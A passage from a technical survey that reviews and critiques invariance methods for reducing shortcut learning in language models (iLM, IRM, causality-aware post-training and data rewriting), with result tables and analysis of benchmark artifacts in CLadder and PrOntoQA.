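Peyrard and colleagues tested iLM on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and on RoBERTa. In one test, they trained the models on two environments, clean Wikipedia articles and articles that still contained their HTML code, and then had them predict hidden words in clean text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, was lower with iLM than with ordinary training, at 4.43 versus 4.71 for DistilBERT and 3.66 versus 3.93 for RoBERTa.

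A second test concerned gender. One environment was unchanged Wikipedia text, and in the other the researchers had swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she". After training, they hid the gendered word in new sentences and compared the model's scores $s_f$ and $s_m$ for the female and male words:

$$B = 1 - H_2\Big(\frac{s_f}{s_f+s_m}\Big).$$

$H_2$ is the binary entropy, so the bias $B$ is 0 when both words get the same score and 1 when one word gets the entire score. Before this training, the average bias was 0.39 for DistilBERT and 0.46 for RoBERTa. The table gives the average bias after training, for a swapped environment one quarter as large as the unchanged one and for two environments of equal size.

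| Training | DistilBERT, one quarter | DistilBERT, equal | RoBERTa, one quarter | RoBERTa, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.372 | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.259 |
| Averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 0.322 | 0.315 | 0.291 | 0.271 |
| iLM | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.290 | 0.267 |

Ordinary training needs a balanced corpus to get the full benefit, while iLM does nearly as well with far less swapped text. But iLM takes equally many batches from each environment, so half its batches are swapped text even when that text makes up only a fifth of the data. The method in the middle row uses the same equal sampling without the game, and it achieves most of the improvement for DistilBERT and nearly all of it for RoBERTa. None of the methods removed the bias. A model that always split its score about 81.5% to 18.5% between the two words would get a value of 0.31.

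The third test used natural environments. Peyrard and colleagues trained on 11 domains of the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and tested on other domains. For DistilBERT, iLM lowered perplexity in new domains by about 4%, from 31.52 to 30.32. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, barely changed (72.12 with ordinary training and 72.45 with iLM). Peyrard and colleagues concede that these domains are not the best environments for the GLUE tasks.

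Perplexity fell much more in the familiar domains, from 26.02 to 20.25. A method that works by giving up unstable cues should normally do worse on familiar text, where those cues still help, so some of the gain probably has another source. Averaging heads without the game also lowered perplexity in familiar domains, to 22.31, but raised it in new ones, to 32.80.

An additional test used English and Farsi Wikipedia as the two environments. Perplexity on a mixed test set fell from 14.56 to 6.44, and Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to recognize the languages and treat them separately. That would be useful for two languages, but a model could keep a separate shortcut for each genre in the same way.

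### Fine-tuning BERT on sentence pairs

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, fine-tuned all of BERT with the IRMv1 penalty. The task was language inference, which means labelling sentence pairs as in MNLI. For their main experiments with BERT, they built two training environments in which a known shortcut was right 70% and 90% of the time. (Grunenwald and colleagues later described this work as including a test with natural genres as environments, but it does not.)

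The first shortcut was an artificial marker at the start of the second sentence. The other two occur naturally. A model can often predict the label from the second sentence alone because annotators left cues in it, and pairs of sentences that share many words tend to be labeled "implies".

Natural cues are harder to vary because researchers can't insert them. For cues in the second sentence, Dranker and colleagues trained an auxiliary model that saw only that sentence. When the model was confident, they counted the cue as right if the model's prediction was right, and as wrong otherwise. They then mixed these examples to create environments where the cue had the desired strength. For word overlap, they used a small model that saw only measures of similarity between the two sentences.

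The table gives accuracy in percent, or F1 for word overlap.

| Shortcut and method | Cue right | Cue uninformative | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted marker, ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| Inserted marker, IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Cues in second sentence, ERM | 97.4 | 84.5 | 62.6 |
| Cues in second sentence, IRM | 91.4 | 82.6 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap, ERM | 96.7 | 85.2 | 62.7 |
| Word overlap, IRM | 95.4 | 83.8 | 64.1 |

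(For the inserted marker, "cue right" means right 80% of the time.)

A model trained without markers reached 88.9% on the examples where the marker was always wrong, so IRM closed a little less than half of the gap. With natural shortcuts, IRM gained 1.5 to 2.5 points where the cue was wrong and lost accuracy elsewhere. Its results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points on the second-sentence cues and 3.9 on word overlap. On two separate test sets for the same kinds of shortcut, IRM did about as well as ERM or worse.

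Some of the remaining errors may not come from shortcuts. All five annotators agreed on only 38% of the pairs where the second-sentence cue was wrong, compared with 60% where it was right, so the pairs with a wrong cue are probably harder for any model.

Dranker and colleagues also varied the share of examples containing a cue, the cue's strength and the amount of data. ERM tended to do better when any of these was low. In the smaller datasets they built for this analysis, some IRM runs did little better than guessing, even on the training data. The loss term should prevent this, but they found no reliable way to set the penalty weight so that it did.

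These environments were designed to reveal the shortcut. When the data already came divided into environments, as it did by reviewer in the WILDS benchmark, IRM did slightly worse than ERM.

### Three mechanisms with a frozen encoder

In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM's success depends on how the shortcut arose. They used DistilBERT with fixed weights to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. ERM and IRM thus had the same features and the same adjustable weights, so any difference between them came from the training objective.

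The three tasks were predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, sorting AG News articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their IMDB plot descriptions. For each task, a shortcut was created in three ways.

- Label-generated: a word such as "moon" or "sun" appears before function words like "the" throughout the text. It matches the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test. Before inserting the words, the researchers changed 20% of the training labels at random.
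- Confounding: a hidden variable changes some of the labels and also determines the inserted word. The word is a slightly less faithful copy of the hidden variable in the second environment, and its opposite in the test.
- Selection: the researchers pick examples so that the label goes with an existing property of the text. Most helpful reviews are positive, for instance, and most romances have long descriptions. The test contains only exceptions, such as short romances and long thrillers.

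The table gives accuracy in percent, with ERM first and IRM second in each pair.

| Mechanism and test | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, familiar | 81.4 / 75.8 | 81.0 / 76.9 | 81.2 / 79.0 |
| Label-generated, OOD | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding, familiar | 86.9 / 83.3 | 86.2 / 74.5 | 74.0 / 71.8 |
| Confounding, OOD | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
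| Selection, familiar | 84.3 / 78.8 | 92.6 / 88.1 | 79.4 / 71.6 |
| Selection, OOD | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM had higher OOD accuracy in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but its accuracy on familiar data was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. Its OOD accuracy also tended to be higher when the shortcut's strength differed more between the two environments. If the shortcut was equally strong in both, IRM had no difference to detect.

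The size of the advantage depended heavily on the random labels, which Grunenwald and colleagues added so that the real content of a text would not outweigh the shortcut. They report results without random labels as part of their search for a penalty weight. The table below gives OOD accuracy for label-generated shortcuts, first for ERM and then for IRM at their chosen penalty weight of 100.

| Labels changed at random | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
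|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 / 67.6 | 80.7 / 73.3 | 51.6 / 68.5 |
| 20% | 11.2 / 67.2 | 41.0 / 80.2 | 14.9 / 73.3 |
| 25% | 6.1 / 67.2 | 30.9 / 80.5 | 7.5 / 73.8 |

With the original labels, ERM beat IRM on AG News by more than seven points. IRM still had a clear advantage on the other two tasks, but it was at most half as large. These results are good evidence that IRM resists a shortcut that predicts noisy labels better than the text does. The benefit may be much smaller in datasets with cleaner labels.

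The evidence on confounding is inconsistent. In the search for a penalty weight, ERM beat IRM at every weight, on every dataset and at every level of label noise, although the accompanying text says that IRM always won. On AG News with 20% of labels changed, ERM scored 81.4% in that search but 24.4% in the main results. ERM does not use the penalty, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. The confounder is also unusual because it equals the true label in half of the examples, which makes the inserted word partly a shortcut generated by the label.

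Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by comparing OOD accuracies, whereas Dranker and colleagues used only validation data that resembled the training data. Performance was fairly similar across the four weights Grunenwald and colleagues tried, but all four lay between 50 and 125, and a developer without OOD data would first have to find that range.

All the datasets had the same balance of labels in training and testing, which matters for tasks where the label is set before the text is written. Suppose "murder" appears in 60% of thriller descriptions and 20% of romance descriptions. If both genres are equally common, a description with this word is a thriller 75% of the time. If romances are four times as common as thrillers, the figure drops to 43%. IRM would treat the word as unstable across these two settings, although writers in each genre use it equally often in both.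 Natural sources of text often differ in their balance of labels, so a method that worked on balanced data may discard useful words there.

### Biographies and actor names

Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. Bias in Bios is a collection of 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired mostly male professions with mostly female ones and trained classifiers to distinguish the two professions in each pair. In one training environment, 99% of the biographies in each profession were of people of its majority gender, and in the other, 80% were. In the test, all were of people of the minority gender.

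Average test accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with the least similar (58.4% to 85.3%). This makes sense because gender is a more useful cue when the rest of the text does not separate the professions well. For the most similar pair, attorney and paralegal, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly below random guessing.

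The link between gender and profession is real, but the researchers set its strength in each of the two environments by resampling the biographies. They again changed 25% of the training labels. In a single run with six professions, ERM still reached 70.6% accuracy when the gender link was reversed, so ordinary training does not always rely on this shortcut.

The other experiment replaced a mention of an actor with "Morgan Freeman" or "Adam Sandler" in 5% of the training film reviews. In the first environment, Freeman always appeared in positive reviews and Sandler in negative ones. In the second, the names matched the labels in this way 85% of the time. Each test review came in three versions: the original, one with the name that matched its label, and one with the misleading name. The last two columns of the table show how many points accuracy fell with the misleading name compared with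 the original review.

| Penalty weight | Overall accuracy (%) | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 25 | 74.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A penalty weight of 100 cut the average loss in accuracy from 18.6 to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy also fell by 3.5 points. The low average is partly misleading because it combines two opposite effects that partly cancel. Putting Sandler's name into a positive review made the model more accurate, while putting Freeman's into a negative one still made it much less accurate. A weight of 75 gave smaller effects in both classes and better overall accuracy.

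Whether the strong penalty is worthwhile depends on how often the names in new reviews are misleading. ERM correctly classified 87.0% of reviews with a fitting name and 57.4% of those with a misleading one, compared with 72.6% and 67.1% for IRM at a weight of 100. If half the names were misleading, so that they carried no information, ERM would still be more accurate (72.2% against 69.9%). IRM would be more accurate only if about 60% or more of the names were misleading, which would require the correlation to reverse.

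### From a linear classifier to the whole model

Testing on reversed shortcuts shows clearly whether a model relies on them, but is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary new text. Feng and colleagues report that BERT, after standard fine-tuning on IMDB film reviews, correctly classified the sentiment of 89.8% of Amazon reviews, 87.1% of Yelp reviews and 78.5% of tweets. None of these natural changes of source made accuracy collapse as it did in the reversed tests.

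Training the encoder too could improve or worsen IRM's performance. The main danger is memorization. If a model fits every training label with near certainty, its loss is close to zero in every environment, and so is the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty. The penalty then stops affecting what the model learns, even if the model relies on a shortcut for most examples and has memorized the exceptions. A linear classifier on 768 features cannot memorize the random labels of 80,000 book reviews, but fine-tuning all of DistilBERT's about 66 million parameters would make memorization much easier.

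A frozen encoder limits what IRM can do. If the features that represent "Adam Sandler" also represent negative sentiment, a linear classifier cannot ignore the name without losing some of the information about sentiment. Training the encoder too could separate the two.

The closest comparison is with Dranker and colleagues, who trained the whole network and found much smaller gains. But they did not add random labels to their natural datasets, where the sentences predicted the label better than the inserted marker did. The small gains could therefore come from the cleaner labels, training the encoder, or both. Fine-tuning the whole of DistilBERT on the nine cases, with and without random labels, would help separate these explanations.

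These experiments resemble pretraining even less. Peyrard and colleagues continued training two small models already pretrained on large corpora, and they warn that large language models may behave differently. A researcher building environments for a classifier can also name a likely shortcut for its one label, but a language model predicts words of every kind, each with its own possible shortcuts. Swapping "he" and "she" in part of a corpus exposes one unwanted correlation, but others stay hidden unless they also differ between the two parts. Building a new split for each would mean removing correlations one by one, which Peyrard and colleagues wanted to avoid.

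## Replacing event names before fine-tuning: causality-aware post-training

If the names in a reasoning question don't affect its answer, one can replace them all before training instead of building a new split for every unwanted correlation. This requires neither environments nor a list of correlations. Gui and Ji based their method, causality-aware post-training (CAPT), on this idea. They accept the result of Lin and colleagues that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the right features. In CAPT, the user supplies the extra information by deciding in advance that names don't matter.

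### One question from start to finish

The question about the husband and the alarm clock is in the style of CLadder, a collection of causal reasoning questions. Its text first lists the causal relations (the husband affects his wife and the alarm clock, and the wife also affects the alarm clock) and then gives the two probabilities that the alarm clock rings. CAPT processes the question in four steps.

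1. Find the events. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, lists the events after seeing two or three worked examples. It assigns each one a numbered symbol. Symbol 1 is the husband, with the value 1 if he sets the alarm and 0 if he does not. Symbols 2 and 3 are the wife and the alarm clock.
2. Replace them. The same model rewrites the question and its worked solution with these symbols. An automatic check repeats the conversion until the symbols are consistent throughout.
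3. Assign random letters. If the draw gives K, D and R, the question now runs: K affects D and R, and D affects R. The probability that R = 1 is 42% when K = 0 and 51% when K = 1. Does K = 1 make R = 1 more likely?
4. Fine-tune. Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, learns to write out the solution and the answer. The solution states the causal graph and the type of question, subtracts one probability from the other, and concludes "yes".

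Test questions also go through the first three steps, so words like "husband" and "alarm clock" never reach the fine-tuned model. A question about fertilizer and tomatoes has the same form as one about alarms by the time the model receives it.

Converting the test questions is probably necessary, because *Disentangling Logic* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned only on abstract logic had trouble with logic problems set in a real context. Gui and Ji do not report how their fine-tuned model does on unconverted questions. Their results therefore reflect both the model that converts the questions and the fine-tuned model that answers them, and a gain in robustness may come from either one.

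### Checking the derivation

Recall that Gui and Ji blame the bias on the factor $P(e \mid X,s)$, which links events $E$ to logical structure $S$ given the prompt $X$, but that this factor sums to 1 and drops out of their equation. What remains is

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{s} P(Y \mid s)\,P(s \mid X),$$

and this is also the expression they derive for a model trained with random letters. As written, the derivation starts from a biased prediction and arrives at an unbiased one without changing anything.

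The condition that random letters are supposed to enforce, $E \perp S \mid X$, holds with or without them. The names are printed in the prompt, so $X$ determines $E$, and once $X$ is given, $E$ cannot depend on $S$.

What matters is whether names and structure are related across the whole collection of questions. To see this, split the prompt into the names $e$ and the remaining wording $t$, and assume that the wording depends only on the structure. Bayes' rule then gives

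$$P(s \mid e,t) \;\propto\; P(t \mid s)\,P(s \mid e).$$

If people had combined names and structures at random, $P(s \mid e)$ would equal $P(s)$, and the names would be useless for inferring the structure. Selection makes these probabilities differ, so a model that infers the structure imperfectly from the wording does better if it also uses the names.

Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the training questions about husbands and alarm clocks, and a partly trained model reads the rest of the question correctly 70% of the time. When its reading points to "no", the probability of "yes" is still

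$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79.$$

In training, the model does best by always answering "yes" to these questions, which is right 90% of the time. The same policy is right only 10% of the time in a test where the proportions are reversed. Replacing the event names with random letters makes $P(s \mid e)$ equal to $P(s)$. If "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, the model will then answer according to its reading and be right 70% of the time in both settings.

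So even if the conversion is perfect, we should expect CAPT to lower accuracy on familiar questions while the model still reads poorly. The example also suggests that once the model's reading is more than 90% reliable, that reading outweighs the names, and replacing them no longer changes the answers.

Gui and Ji's second argument addresses bias already inside a pretrained model, using the unobserved common cause $U$ of names and answers. Here the algebra does contain a bias, because names are evidence about $U$, and $U$ affects the answer. Replacing the names cuts the link from $U$ to $E$, so $U$ sums out of the equation. However, both $U$ and this step make sense for a population of texts but not for a model with fixed weights.

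The letters have to be random because fixed ones could become new cues. In the usual worked solutions for CLadder, X is the cause and Y the outcome. If the first event were always A and the second always B, a model could again learn which letters go with which answers. When Gui and Ji assigned letters in alphabetical order, accuracy rose quickly at first but ended significantly lower than with random letters. This fits their explanation, but random letters also add variety to a very small training set, which could account for some of the difference. A model trained on 100 questions goes through the set 128 times in 3,200 training steps of four examples each.

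### Two sets of generated questions

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, the first of the two test collections. A program generates a small hierarchy of concepts, picks a chain of steps through it, and turns both into simple sentences. A question might state that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, and then ask whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. Extra sentences keep a model from guessing the answer without following the chain.

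The hierarchy can be true, false ("All mammals are cats") or fictional, with invented words such as "wumpus". Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, did much better with true hierarchies. Its accuracy on true hierarchies did not fall when the chain grew from three steps to five, which they attribute to the model using what it already knew to skip steps. World knowledge is therefore a strong shortcut in PrOntoQA, but it fails when the stated facts are false.

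CLadder contains 10,112 yes-or-no questions, according to Vamosi and Forkert (2025) in *CRAwDAD*. They cover statistical association, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Each question starts from a causal graph over yes-or-no variables (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025). A program computes the correct answer, and a template turns the graph and the query into English. Some questions have familiar content. Others replace one variable with an unrelated concept, as in "ear shape affects lung tar deposits", or give all the variables invented names.

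Gui and Ji made three corresponding versions of PrOntoQA, here called familiar, swapped and invented. They fine-tuned on questions with familiar content and tested on all three versions.

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini, answering directly, got 83.50% of familiar PrOntoQA questions right but only 61.25% of swapped ones. It got 78.00% with invented names, so removing misleading content helped even without training. There was no sign of a name-based shortcut on CLadder, where GPT-4o-mini scored 56.44% on familiar questions and 59.13% on swapped ones, and the larger GPT-4o scored between 55.58% and 55.76% on all three kinds.

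### What fine-tuning with letters achieved

The table gives accuracy in percent for models that write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o was not fine-tuned, and its second row gives results with worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and training data | PrOntoQA, familiar | PrOntoQA, swapped | PrOntoQA, invented | CLadder, familiar | CLadder, swapped | CLadder, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
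| GPT-4o | 86.50 | 80.25 | 80.50 | 70.00 | 71.15 | 72.36 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.50 | 73.50 | 80.00 | 72.88 | 71.15 | 74.41 |
| Ordinary, 100 questions | 99.50 | 70.75 | 79.00 | 67.98 | 68.85 | 62.70 |
| CAPT, 100 questions | 87.50 | 82.50 | 81.00 | 75.96 | 77.98 | 69.43 |
| Ordinary, 200 questions | 100.00 | 75.00 | 80.25 | 68.65 | 68.85 | 66.11 |
| CAPT, 200 questions | 95.00 | 88.50 | 92.00 | 79.04 | 79.90 | 73.73 |
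| Ordinary, 90% of the data | 100.00 | 74.00 | 83.75 | 95.38 | 95.67 | 88.09 |
| CAPT, 90% of the data | 99.50 | 93.00 | 96.75 | 93.08 | 94.62 | 88.57 |

CAPT appears to remove a shortcut on PrOntoQA. With 100 training questions, it raised accuracy on swapped questions by almost 12 points and lowered it on familiar ones by 12. With more data, ordinary fine-tuning stayed at 74.00% on swapped questions, while CAPT rose to 93.00%. If a model can answer every familiar question from what it knows about cats and prime numbers, training on more of them does little to teach it to follow the stated facts.

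The gap was even larger when the models learned to give only the final answer. With 90% of the data, ordinary fine-tuning scored 58.00% on swapped PrOntoQA questions, while CAPT scored 91.50%. Writing out the reasoning therefore removes part of the bias on its own, as Gui and Ji argue, but replacing the names removes more.

On CLadder with 100 questions, CAPT improved accuracy by 8.0 points on familiar questions, 9.1 on swapped ones and 6.7 on those with invented names. Removing a shortcut based on names doesn't explain these gains well, because it should mainly help where names mislead the model, and ordinary fine-tuning did no worse on swapped questions than on familiar ones. A likelier reason is that conversion makes the questions shorter and more uniform, so a small model can learn the format from fewer examples. That is useful when labelled questions are expensive, but it is a separate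 benefit from OOD generalization.

With 90% of the data, CAPT lost its advantage on CLadder, scoring 94.62% on swapped questions compared with 95.67% for ordinary fine-tuning. These percentages fit a test set of 1,040 questions, in which case the methods would differ by only 11 answers. CAPT's results with answers alone were also uneven. At 200 training questions, it lowered accuracy on swapped CLadder questions from 68.85% to 63.75%.

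### Claims that go beyond the table

Gui and Ji report that CAPT lowers accuracy on familiar questions by no more than 3%, and they take this as evidence that GPT-4o-mini finds events reliably. The drop is within 3% on CLadder, and on PrOntoQA when the model is fine-tuned on 90% of the data. But with only 100 PrOntoQA questions for fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 12 points with written reasoning and 10.75 points with answers alone. With 200, it fell by 5 and 7.25 points.

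Most of the early drop probably occurs because the model loses world knowledge as a cue before it has learned to do without it. These drops do not show that the conversion is poor. The converter was the same at every training size, and with 90% of the data the model answered 99.50% of familiar questions correctly. That accuracy would be nearly impossible if the conversion had made many of those questions unanswerable.

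Comparing accuracy on the three kinds of question after conversion is a better test of the conversion. If GPT-4o-mini converted all of them perfectly and they had the same mix of logical structures, they would be indistinguishable, and the fine-tuned model should be equally accurate on each. On PrOntoQA with 90% of the data, its accuracy was 99.50% on familiar questions, 96.75% on invented ones and 93.00% on swapped ones. The 6.5-point gap between familiar and swapped questions is too large to be sampling error in sets of about 400 questions. Either the swapped questions have a different mix of logical structures, or GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes when the content is strange. The second possibility would contradict the assumption that finding events is practically free of bias.

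Even the worked examples for the converter contain a mistake. One, about the number 127, has separate symbols for "real number" and the adjective "real". The original question asks whether 127 is not real, but the converted question uses the symbol for "real number". The answer is the same here, but the mistake would change the problem in a question where only one of the two terms applied.

Gui and Ji also measure bias by the standard deviation of accuracy across the three kinds of question. They report that CAPT lowers it significantly, but on CLadder it rose in three of the six comparisons. With 100 questions and written reasoning, for example, it rose from 3.33 to 4.47, although CAPT was more accurate on all three kinds. The standard deviation can also fall because a model gets worse on familiar questions. The table does not include a measure of variation between training runs, which could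 be large when a model learns from 100 examples.

The paper also claims that a small model fine-tuned with CAPT on 100 questions outperforms larger models. CAPT clearly beat GPT-4o on familiar and swapped CLadder questions. On PrOntoQA, it led GPT-4o without examples by only 0.5 to 2.25 points, or at most nine questions out of 400. On CLadder questions with invented names, GPT-4o with examples scored 74.41% and CAPT scored 69.43%. CAPT was still slightly behind when fine-tuned on 200 questions.

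### How much of the work the converter does

The comparison with GPT-4o is also unfair, because the three-billion-parameter model receives questions that a larger model has already simplified, whereas GPT-4o had to answer the originals. A fair comparison would give GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the simplified questions too.

In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested such a translation on PrOntoQA questions with false facts and chains of one to three steps. Three open models with 10 to 14 billion parameters translated each question into a standard logical form, and Z3, a conventional logic program, worked out the answer. Accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% without any fine-tuning. Once a competent model has turned a PrOntoQA question into symbols, little is left to learn. CAPT's conversion is less complete, though, because the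 small model still has to find the right chain among the converted sentences.

Having the small model convert its own questions is one way to separate the two contributions. Gui and Ji report no such test for CAPT, but *AbstRaL* (2025) describes a similar one for a method that trains models on problems with symbols in place of numbers. That method normally uses a larger model to pick out the given values. When the reasoning model did this itself, performance fell only slightly.

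The paper also doesn't explain how the conversion works on a new question. The template for GPT-4o-mini has one slot for the question and another for the worked solution, including the answer, which a user with a new question wouldn't have. The paper describes the procedure as the same at test time but doesn't explain what fills the second slot. If the slot contained the correct solution, the converter could use it to decide which words to treat as the same event, and the test would be easier than real use.

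Newer models do well on both collections without conversion. McGinness and Baumgartner found that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given a worked example, correctly answered nearly all of the PrOntoQA questions with false facts. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored between 94% and 95% on every version of CLadder, including the one with swapped content.

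### Shortcuts that letters leave in place

A model can score high on CLadder without causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues found that the program that generates the questions builds in patterns that predict the answers. For questions of the same type as the alarm question, it is nearly always enough to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This comparison is the correct calculation for the alarm, because the husband's action and the ringing have no common cause. If there were a confounder, the calculation would have to adjust for it. But the first two numbers separate "yes" from "no" almost perfectly across this type of question, even when the text contains as many as seven probabilities.

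In another type of question, about collider bias, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a negation. Whatever the numbers are, the answer to "Does talent affect effort?" is always "no", and the answer to "Does talent not affect effort?" is "yes".

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees, on features such as these probabilities, the length of the question and whether it contained certain phrases. The random forest answered 87% of CLadder questions correctly. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the model Gui and Ji used, on ordinary CLadder questions. Its accuracy rose from 52% to over 80% with 2,000 examples and to over 94% with 16,000.

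CAPT removes none of these patterns. The converted alarm question still contains 42%, 51% and a request to say whether one event makes another more likely. These patterns also help explain why ordinary fine-tuning caught up on CLadder. A rule about the order of two numbers works equally well for alarms, ear shapes and invented words, so changing the content does not reveal that a model relies on the rule.

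The causal graph divides a question into events, which don't matter to the answer, and logical structure, which does. It leaves out the order in which a template prints the probabilities, even though that order predicts the answer. A data-generation graph for CLadder would need another variable for the program that wrote the questions, and the remedy would have to vary the templates as well as the event names.

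A separately built test can reveal such a dependence. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a similar set of counterfactual questions, to test models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLadder questions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A CAPT-trained model's accuracy on CounterBench would be better evidence of general reasoning than its accuracy on another version of CLadder. However, CounterBench has patterns too, since the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on it.

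### Two routes to a placeholder

Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues had started from a prediction graph and also replaced names with placeholders. Their method differs from causality-aware post-training in what a placeholder stands for and when the replacement happens.

Wang and colleagues replace entities in the prompt of an already trained model and define each placeholder by a short list of names. When the original person and the original company were at the same position in their lists, the model could match them up again, and it gave memorized answers much more often. Gui and Ji replace whole events, including their two possible states, with letters that they leave undefined. They also fine-tune a model on the result.

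Each design suits its task. Relation extraction needs some of the information in a name, whereas a PrOntoQA question states all the facts needed to answer it, so a definition would only bring back the misleading content. But this difference follows from the tasks, and someone starting from either graph could have noticed it. CAPT's success on PrOntoQA is evidence for replacing names, but it gives little reason to draw one graph before the other.

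Testing whether the graph matters requires a case where the two kinds of analysis recommend different things. Suppose a model must predict from written reports whether a shipment will pass inspection. In the training data, 90% of shipments through one port pass, compared with 10% through another. The ports may apply different rules, or they may apply the same rules, but whoever assembled the reports mostly chose passes from the first port and failures from the second.

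If both histories lead to identical training data, ordinary fine-tuning produces the same model in both cases, with the same dependence on port names. The prediction graph, and any remedy based on it alone, would therefore also be the same. A data-generation graph has an arrow from port to outcome only in the first history, so someone using it would keep the port names in that history and replace them in the second. Testing on new shipments from each history would show which policy works.

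With artificial data, the outcome is almost certain because the experimenter knows how the data were generated. A harder test would use real tasks with texts from several sources. One team would decide which names to replace from what is known about how the texts and labels came about. A second team would measure which names change the model's answers and replace those. Both would use the same converter, placeholders, base model and training examples, and neither would see the test sources beforehand. The informative tasks are those on which the two lists differ, for example because the model relies on a place name that really does determine the label, or because it ignores a name that it would learn to use during fine-tuning. If the first team's models were more accurate on new sources in such cases, the choice of graph would matter in practice. PrOntoQA is unsuitable for this test because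 both teams would replace every name.

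## Other uses of invariance in fine-tuning and preference training

Replacing names with symbols works when someone knows in advance that the names don't matter. In most training data for language models, the misleading cue could equally be a negation word, the length of an answer or the order of two options, and nobody has a complete list of such cues. Several groups have therefore tried other ways to build invariance into training. Some rewrite the data, some alter the gradients, and some add a penalty during preference training.

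### Rewriting data until a cue carries no information

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, start from a condition on the training data. A biased feature $B$ should give no information about the answer $Y$:

$$IG(Y,B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B) = 0,$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. They also want all answers to be equally common, so the condition becomes a matter of counting. For each value of the feature, every answer must appear about equally often.

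Suppose a dataset has 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and negation words appear in 100 positive and 300 negative ones. Knowing whether a review contains a negation word then gives about 0.12 bits of information about its sentiment. If a language model adds negation words to 200 of the other positive reviews without changing their opinions, the information falls to zero. In Sun and colleagues' example, "remembering" becomes "cannot forget" in a sentence that praises a trip. They use linear programming to find the smallest number of rewrites needed.

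Training uses no separate environments. The method assumes that the relation between an answer and its causes holds in every dataset, while the relation between an answer and a biased feature varies. Sun and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite the data, fine-tuned both that model and Gemma2-9B on the rewritten data, and tested them on other datasets for the same task. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the tasks.

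| Test set | Llama, original data | Llama, rewritten data | Gemma, original data | Gemma, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, familiar (MNLI) | 84.3 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| Language inference, new source (SNLI) | 71.2 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| Language inference, misleading word overlap (HANS) | 69.4 | 72.3 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrases, familiar (QQP) | 86.3 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
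| Paraphrases, new source (MRPC) | 75.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| Paraphrases, misleading word overlap (PAWS) | 62.2 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 60.5 |

We would expect a small loss on familiar data and a gain elsewhere if the models had stopped relying on a shortcut. On sentiment and question answering, the gains on new sources were at most 0.4 points. Gemma benefited from data that Llama had rewritten to remove Llama's own biases, so the two models probably share some of them. But rewriting also makes the text more varied, which could help by itself. A fair control would be to rewrite the same number of examples but leave the correlation in place.

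The condition also applies to only one feature at a time. Suppose a review is positive exactly when it is long and contains a negation, or is short and contains none. If all four combinations of length and negation are equally common, neither feature alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. The data would meet the condition, but a model could still learn the combination as a shortcut.

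### Finding biased features through the model

Sun and colleagues choose the features with a method from *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024) rather than by hand. The method looks for pairs of examples that a model represents in almost the same way although their correct answers differ. If the representation captured the meaning, examples with similar representations should have the same answer, so whatever the two examples share in the model's representation is suspect.

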